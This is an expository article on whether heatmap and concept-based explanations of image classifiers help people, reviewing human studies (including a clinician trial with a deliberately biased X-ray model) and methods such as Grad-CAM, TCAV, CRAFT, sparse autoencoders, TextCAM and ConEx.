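Doctors know far more about the images than online workers do, so they might be better at noticing when a heatmap marks the wrong thing. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. About half saw an AI model's predictions without heatmaps, and the others saw both.

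Some predictions came from a deliberately biased model. For example, it gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73.0 percent accurate. The predictions changed this by the following number of percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

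With the biased model, heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost, a gain that was not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible, but heatmaps did not recover the full loss.

The biased model's heatmaps gave a clue by marking parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as areas of low bone density. Clinicians had to notice this, infer from it that the prediction was unreliable, and disregard the prediction. The participants in the husky experiment had an easier job. They studied 15 images from one classifier, saw many of its mistakes, and only had to work out its rule.

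In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Local explanations marked the important region of the chest X-ray, much as a heatmap does, while global explanations showed a similar image from an earlier case. When the AI's advice was correct, the physicians were right 92.8 percent of the time with local explanations and 85.3 percent with global ones. When the advice was wrong, these figures fell to 23.6 and 26.1 percent.

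Marking a region therefore helped physicians accept good advice but not reject bad advice. The explanations may not have caused the errors, since a confident wrong suggestion can mislead people even without an explanation. But neither study gives hospitals much reason to add heatmaps as protection against wrong predictions.

### Comparing the experiments

The studies measured different things, so their results are easier to compare next to what people achieved without a heatmap or by guessing:

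| Task | People | Maps | With maps | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a classifier that uses the background | Online workers | Grad-CAM | 82% | 62% without maps |
| Predict a classifier of similar foxes | Online workers | Grad-CAM | 54% | 60% without maps |
| Rate a classifier that has a shortcut, without a warning | About half had trained a model | SmoothGrad | 3 out of 5 | 4 without maps |
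| Tell whether a photograph or its caption mattered | Online workers | Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad | 52% | 50% by guessing |
| Name the target from two classes | Online workers | Guided Grad-CAM | 61% | 50% by guessing |
| Judge single answers on ImageNet | Lay people | Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 72.4% with confidence only |
| Diagnose with a biased model | Clinicians | Heatmaps on X-rays | 9.1 points lost | 11.3 points lost without maps |

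SmoothGrad significantly helped people predict the husky-or-wolf classifier's answers, but it didn't lead people to reject a dog-breed classifier that used a shortcut. Differences between the tasks may explain this. Participants in the husky-or-wolf task saw the classifier's answers, half of them wrong, on contrasting images and could test their guesses against new examples. Recommending a classifier also depends on how serious someone thinks a fault is, so a participant could notice the shortcut and still rate the classifier a 3.

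Where the studies overlap, they all found that heatmaps do little to protect people against wrong answers. This was true for both lay people and physicians, and for Grad-CAM as well as other explanations. Expertise did not clearly help, but no study gave enough experts and lay people the same task and heatmaps to settle whether it does.

The studies also support part of the prediction about location. The largest gain came when the classifier relied on something away from the object, and the maps failed when the classes differed in details of the same region. The caption experiment shows that separate locations aren't enough if the maps are unfaithful. The most direct test of the prediction would keep the images the same and change only whether a network relied on shape or colour, and none of these experiments did that.

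## Naming the features behind a heatmap

A list of the channels behind a heatmap is useful only if it names what each channel detects. The names can come from labelled images, a user's own examples, or a second model that connects images with text. Some methods show typical image patches instead of names.

### Names for single channels

Selvaraju and colleagues tried to describe their heatmaps in words, using channel names from Network Dissection. This method compares where each channel is active with outlines that people have drawn around objects, parts and materials in images. For every channel and label, it divides the area where the channel is highly active and the label also applies by the area where at least one of the two is true. If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the channel is named after that label. Selvaraju and colleagues then sorted the channels of the last convolutional layer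 by their Grad-CAM weights for the predicted class and listed the names of the top five and bottom five.

The network was a VGG-16 that classified places. For a photograph of a bookstore, the names with the highest weights included "book" and "shelf", and those with the lowest included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". For a waterfall, the important names were "water" and "stratified".

The names of negatively weighted channels add information that a heatmap can't show. A sky channel that is inactive across the whole image adds nothing to the map, like the snout channel in the Irish setter example, but its negative weight means that some sky would lower the bookstore score.

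However, sorting by weight alone lists the features to which the score is most sensitive, which are not necessarily the ones that produced it. A channel's contribution also depends on its activation, so sorting by weight times activation would list the features that contributed.

Selvaraju and colleagues also show two failures. In one, the network answered "rope bridge" for a scene without any rope, and the names were "water" and "bridge". Those names fit the wrong answer but don't explain why the network predicted rope. In the other, the heatmap for "elevator door" marked a door, but "door" was missing from the list because no door channel had reached the threshold. The threshold was only 0.05, which two areas of equal size reach if they share a tenth of their extent. A feature that mattered can therefore go unnamed, and a named channel may match its name poorly.

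A list of feature names also doesn't show where each feature appears in the image. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) adds these locations by modifying layer-wise relevance propagation. Concept relevance propagation keeps only the part of the class score that passes back through one chosen channel and traces it to the pixels, producing a separate heatmap for that channel's share of the score. In a network that ends in average pooling and one linear layer, channel $k$ starts this backward pass with $w^c_k A^k_{ij}/Z$ in each cell, which is exactly what a CAM sums across channels. A person then works out what the channel detects by looking at example images, cropped to the parts that were relevant to it.

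All of this works best if one channel corresponds to one concept, but Kuroki and Yamasaki found that the match is many-to-many. When they used two existing methods to find the ResNet-50 channel that best matched a concept, the channel varied from image to image, and a high matching score didn't guarantee a good match. Their own method therefore combines channels. On average, 15.4 percent of the energy in its maps fell inside the area people had labelled with the concept, compared with 14.6 percent for the better of the two single-channel methods. Small object parts keep both figures low, and the gains on the other two measures were larger, but combining channels doesn't solve the problem by itself.

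### A concept as a direction

TCAV, the method that *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* introduced, represents a concept by a direction in a layer's activations, so the concept can involve any number of channels. The user defines it with example images:

1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped objects, and a set of random images. Some of the experiments used only 30 images for a concept.
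2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations of one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The vector of length 1 at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the concept images, is the concept vector $v$.
4. For each image $x$ of the target class, compute how fast the logit rises when the activations $A$ move in the direction of $v$:

$$S(x)=\nabla_A\, y^c(x)\cdot v$$

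5. Report the share of the class's images for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.

TCAV can separate the stripe classifier from the ear classifier, whose heatmaps were identical. Suppose both use the same layer, with an average activation of $s$ in a stripe channel and $e$ in an ear channel, and that the stripe classifier's logit is $2s$ and the ear classifier's is $2e$. If the concept vector for stripes is $(1, 0)$, the logit's derivative along that vector is 2 for the stripe classifier and 0 for the ear classifier.

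The result depends on the example images. If most of the striped objects are cats with pointed ears, the vector might be $(0.8, 0.6)$, which gives derivatives of 1.6 and 1.2. Both are positive, so both classifiers get a TCAV score of 1 and stripes seem equally important to both. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* reports a similar association. When the researchers sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

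A concept vector can also be meaningless. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 100,352 activations, and with that many dimensions a linear boundary can separate almost any two sets of 30 images. TCAV therefore repeats the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and keeps a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The concepts that passed this test included red for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds.

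The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. If only average pooling and one linear layer follow the chosen layer, the gradient is the same for every image. $S(x)$ is then also the same for every image, so the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. An earlier layer allows scores between 0 and 1, but Fel, Picard and colleagues, who developed the next method, warn that the derivatives get noisier further from the output.

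TCAV describes a whole class and doesn't show where a concept appears in a photograph. More importantly, someone has to think of the concept before TCAV can test for it. This fits the earlier dog-breed experiment, in which people rejected the faulty classifier only if they had both been warned about shortcuts and seen TCAV results.

### Concepts from the network's own activations

Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, avoid choosing concepts in advance. They collect images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not it is right, and cut them into patches. They enlarge each patch to the network's input size, run it through the network and average each channel over its positions. The averages form a table $A$ with a row for each patch and a column for each channel. CRAFT approximates this table as the product of two smaller ones that contain no negative numbers:

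$$A\approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, described by how strongly it involves each channel. Each row of $U$ gives the amount of each concept a patch contains. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts in all their experiments. People interpret a concept by looking at the patches that contain the most of it.

A small example shows how this can deal with a channel that responds to two things. Suppose a layer has a fur channel, a channel that responds to both cats and cars, and a wheel channel. Three patches show a cat, a car, and a cat on a car:

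$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2&0\\0&1&3\\2&3&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\2&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The two rows on the far right are the concepts "cat" and "car". In the third patch, the mixed channel has an activation of 3, with 2 coming from the cat and 1 from the car. If a linear layer gives the three channels weights of 1, 0.5 and −1 for "tiger cat", the patch adds 0.5 to the logit. A heatmap would show only that small total, but splitting it by concept shows that the cat contributed 3 and the car −2.5.

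Real networks often have several layers after the chosen one, so these contributions aren't simple sums. CRAFT then measures a concept's importance by varying it. It multiplies each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the remaining layers and records the output $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is

$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

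where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for the random numbers of all the other concepts. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when everything except concept $i$ stays fixed. It includes effects that concept $i$ has only in combination with others.

In the example, the output is $3M_1-2.5M_2$, and the Sobol indices are 0.59 for the cat and 0.41 for the car. Both indices are positive even though the car lowers the "tiger cat" score, so they don't show the direction of a concept's effect. To find the direction, one has to remove the concept and see whether the score rises or falls.

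Fel and colleagues tested the ranking by deleting and inserting concepts instead of pixels, on 100,000 images with five random seeds. The output changed faster when they ranked the concepts by Sobol index than by TCAV score. The test somewhat favours the Sobol index, because the index also measures how the output responds when concepts shrink.

Finally, CRAFT draws a map for each concept by using the concept's amount as the target instead of the class logit. This requires the gradient of the concept amounts $U$ with respect to the activations. Fel and colleagues compute it with implicit differentiation, which differentiates the solution of an optimisation problem without differentiating through each step of the solver. Any heatmap method can then produce the map, and they use Grad-CAM. The maps are as coarse as other Grad-CAM maps, but each one comes with a set of patches.

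### The astronaut and the shovel

A ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as "shovel", and an ordinary heatmap gave no indication why. CRAFT found two influential concepts. One was dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels. The other covered the astronaut's legs, and matching patches from other images showed ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow.

This explanation is much more specific than a heatmap, and it suggests a checkable fault in the training images. But the label "ski pants" is the researchers' interpretation of a set of patches. The network might have responded to thick folds of pale fabric, or to legs against a bright background. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to define and that naming them can introduce confirmation bias.

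CRAFT splits concepts that are hard to understand into smaller ones. It takes the 10 percent of patches where a concept is strongest and factorises their activations in an earlier layer. In a test of whether the groups made sense, people saw five patches and had to pick the one from a different concept. Lay people were right 61 percent of the time with the original concepts and 67 percent with the smaller ones. For machine-learning experts, the figures were 70 and 75 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing would give 20 percent, so the groups are coherent to people, though far from obvious.

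### Sparse autoencoders

Fel later showed that concept extraction in general is a form of dictionary learning, which means describing each set of activations as a combination of a few entries from a learned list. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers first used widely on language models and have since applied to vision models, belong to the same family. They compute the amounts $f$ from the activations $a$ in one step and then rebuild the activations:

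$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}(Ea+b),\qquad \hat a=Df+d$$

Training adjusts both steps so that $\hat a$ is close to $a$ while few entries of $f$ are active at once. The list usually has many more entries than the layer has channels. It covers all classes together, whereas CRAFT makes a short list for each class. A longer list can separate finer features, but someone then has more features to name.

If a linear layer with weights $w$ follows, entry $j$ contributes $f_j\,(w\cdot D_j)$ to the logit, where $D_j$ is the entry's column in $D$. The autoencoder's reconstruction error also contributes $w\cdot(a-\hat a)$. Reporting this remainder would show how much of the score the named features don't account for.

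### Whether concepts help people

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on the same three tasks in which people had used heatmaps to try to predict a classifier's answers. They also tested ACE, an older method that cuts images into segments and groups those with similar activations. A Utility of 1 again means that people did no better than without an explanation.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
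|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Best heatmap method for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts without maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts with maps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

People shown CRAFT explanations correctly predicted about 94 percent of the classifier's answers on huskies and wolves, compared with 82 percent for Grad-CAM and 62 percent without an explanation. On the foxes, they correctly predicted 52 percent, compared with 60 percent without an explanation.

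Adding concepts helped more on the huskies and wolves, where location alone was enough to reveal the shortcut, than on the foxes, where the heatmaps highlighted similar-looking regions. If heatmaps failed only because they leave out what the network recognised, concepts should have helped more on the foxes. Even on the leaves, where the useful details share a small area, CRAFT was only slightly ahead of the best heatmaps.

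One could defend the view by arguing that CRAFT didn't supply the missing information. It shows image patches, and a lay person may find patches of a kit fox's ear and a red fox's ear as similar as the highlighted regions. The patches don't show whether the network used the ear's size, outline or colour. On this account, people would need the name of the property rather than more pictures of the region.

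The other possibility, as in the heatmap experiment, is that the ResNet-50 follows no rule about foxes that people could learn from a few examples. The experiment can't show which is right, and it was small, with 22 people in the CRAFT group for foxes. The people in the heatmap groups had taken part in the earlier study, so chance differences between the groups may have played a role.

The result at least rules out the claim that every concept-based explanation will succeed where heatmaps fail. A better test would use classifiers with known rules that differ only in which property of an object they use, such as one that relies on colour and one that relies on shape.

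### Words from a second model

TextCAM, by Zhao and colleagues, does supply names of properties. It gets them from CLIP, which represents images and text as vectors in the same space. For each channel, TextCAM finds the training images with the highest and lowest average activations, and computes the direction $p_k$ in CLIP's space that best separates the two groups. It then adds up the directions, weighting each by the channel's CAM weight $w^c_k$ and its average activation $a_k$ on the photograph:

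$$T=\sum_k w^c_k\,a_k\,p_k$$

The sum has the same form as a heatmap, but it combines meanings instead of positions. To turn $T$ into words, TextCAM approximates it with a combination of word vectors. Penalties keep the list short and discourage synonyms. TextCAM can also assign each channel to one of the chosen words and draw a map for each word. For an American egret, the words included "gangly", "feathered" and "long-necked", and their maps highlighted different regions.

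The earlier test with coloured cubes and balls, in which the shape and colour heads had nearly identical heatmaps, is close to the experiment needed to follow up the fox result, but it had no human participants. TextCAM chose from a list of six words. On 100 new images for each head, it always chose the right shape for the shape head and the right colour for the colour head. This is good evidence that the channel weights contain the information that the heatmap loses. However, the task was easy because the list was short and included the classifiers' own labels.

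Zhao and colleagues also tried to repair a classifier that used colour as a shortcut for shape. In its training images, 90 percent of cubes were blue, 90 percent of balls were red and 90 percent of cylinders were yellow. They switched off 175 of the network's 2,048 channels, which they had identified as carrying colour. Accuracy rose from 75.7 to 84.3 percent on images with balanced colours, and TextCAM's words shifted from colours to shapes. The Grad-CAM maps still highlighted the same regions, so they would not have revealed the change.

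The network may still rely on colour. On images with the same colour bias as the training set, accuracy also rose, from 87.7 to 95.3 percent. The gap between biased and balanced images was 12 points before the change and 11 after. If the classifier had switched to shape alone, the gap should have nearly disappeared. The shift in TextCAM's words may therefore overstate the change in the classifier. Zhao and colleagues chose the channels with a separate linear classifier for colour rather than with TextCAM, so the repair is weak evidence that TextCAM's words can guide such a repair.

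Kuroki and Yamasaki instead train a small extra network to predict CLIP's description of an image from the classifier's activations. They then apply Grad-CAM with a concept's score as the target to map where the concept is. That map doesn't show whether the classifier uses the concept, because the extra network can learn from information that the classifier ignores. They therefore suppress the channels most important to the concept, one at a time, and record how far the class probability falls.

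### Checking the concepts in ConEx

ConEx, by Elisha and colleagues, also automates the choice of concepts. The language model GPT-4o proposes attributes for each class, such as "long sharp beak" or "yellow legs" for a green heron. A segmentation model then looks for each attribute in photographs of the class. ConEx keeps an attribute if it is found in at least 15 percent of the photographs and covers enough of the object. For each attribute, ConEx averages the activations of 100 segments that show the attribute and subtracts the average of 100 that show something else. The difference gives the channel weights for a map of the attribute, which ConEx multiplies by a relevance map for the class.

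In one study, 58 people each saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and chose the matching explanation from five candidates. They were right 72 percent of the time with ConEx, 58 percent with ACE and 34 percent with MCD, another concept method. This shows that people can recognise ConEx's concepts, but not that the concepts help them understand the classifier. Participants did not have to predict the classifier's answers, and no group saw ordinary heatmaps.

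The way ConEx selects concepts also limits the faults it can find. A language model listing a wolf's attributes will probably include fur and ears. Even if it included snow, the coverage rule would tend to remove it, because snow lies outside the animal. Reliance on background such as snow is the kind of shortcut that a plain heatmap reveals best.

ConEx also has trouble with two attributes in the same place. It measures an attribute's effect by blanking out the region where its map is high and recording the relative drop in the class probability:

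$$\frac{p^c(x)-p^c(x\setminus k)}{p^c(x)}$$

Here $x\setminus k$ is the photograph with the region for attribute $k$ blanked out. If "yellow beak" and "long beak" have the same region, blanking it removes both, so this step gives them the same effect and can't separate colour from shape. Their relevance maps can still differ.

Elisha and colleagues tested faithfulness on computer-generated birds, whose beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails can be removed one at a time. They compared the importance an explanation assigns to each part with how far the logit falls when that part is removed. The score is $(1+\rho)/2$, where $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the two, so an unrelated ranking gets 0.5. ConEx scored 0.64, the highest of six methods, and Grad-CAM scored 0.56, the second-lowest. These scores correspond to average correlations of about 0.28 and 0.12. Even with the right parts given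 in advance, ConEx's ranking of them agreed only weakly with their measured effects.

### Testing a name

The methods fail in different ways, depending on where the concepts and names come from:

| Method | Source of the concepts | Source of the names | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM with Network Dissection | Single channels | Labelled images | Missing or poorly matched names |
| Concept relevance propagation | Single channels | The viewer | One channel with several meanings |
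| TCAV | The user's examples | The user | Unsuspected concepts, biased examples |
| CRAFT | Factorised activations | The viewer | Patches that fit several names |
| TextCAM | Channels and their weights | CLIP and a word list | A word for something that merely accompanies the feature |
| ConEx | A language model's list | The same list | Shortcuts outside the object |

Names from CLIP need particular care because they describe what a channel's top images have in common. If those images all show zebras on dry grass, "striped", "zebra" and "savanna" fit equally well, but the channel may respond to only one of these features. If the word list lacks the right term, CLIP will still return the nearest available one.

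The randomisation test applies to concepts as well as heatmaps. When Fel and colleagues extracted concepts for "chain saw" from a network with random weights, CRAFT grouped patches mainly by colour, and they looked nothing like the original concepts. The concepts CRAFT finds therefore depend on what the network learned. As with heatmaps, passing this test doesn't show that any particular concept is right.

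The most direct way to check a feature's name is to treat it as a prediction. If ski pants helped lead the classifier to label the astronaut a shovel, giving the astronaut plain dark trousers should lower the "shovel" logit, and adding ski pants to other photographs should raise it. A second edit of similar size that leaves the named feature alone, such as changing the colour of the backpack, shows how much the logit moves anyway. Separate edits to the trousers' colour, folds and outline can then show whether "ski pants" was the right name.
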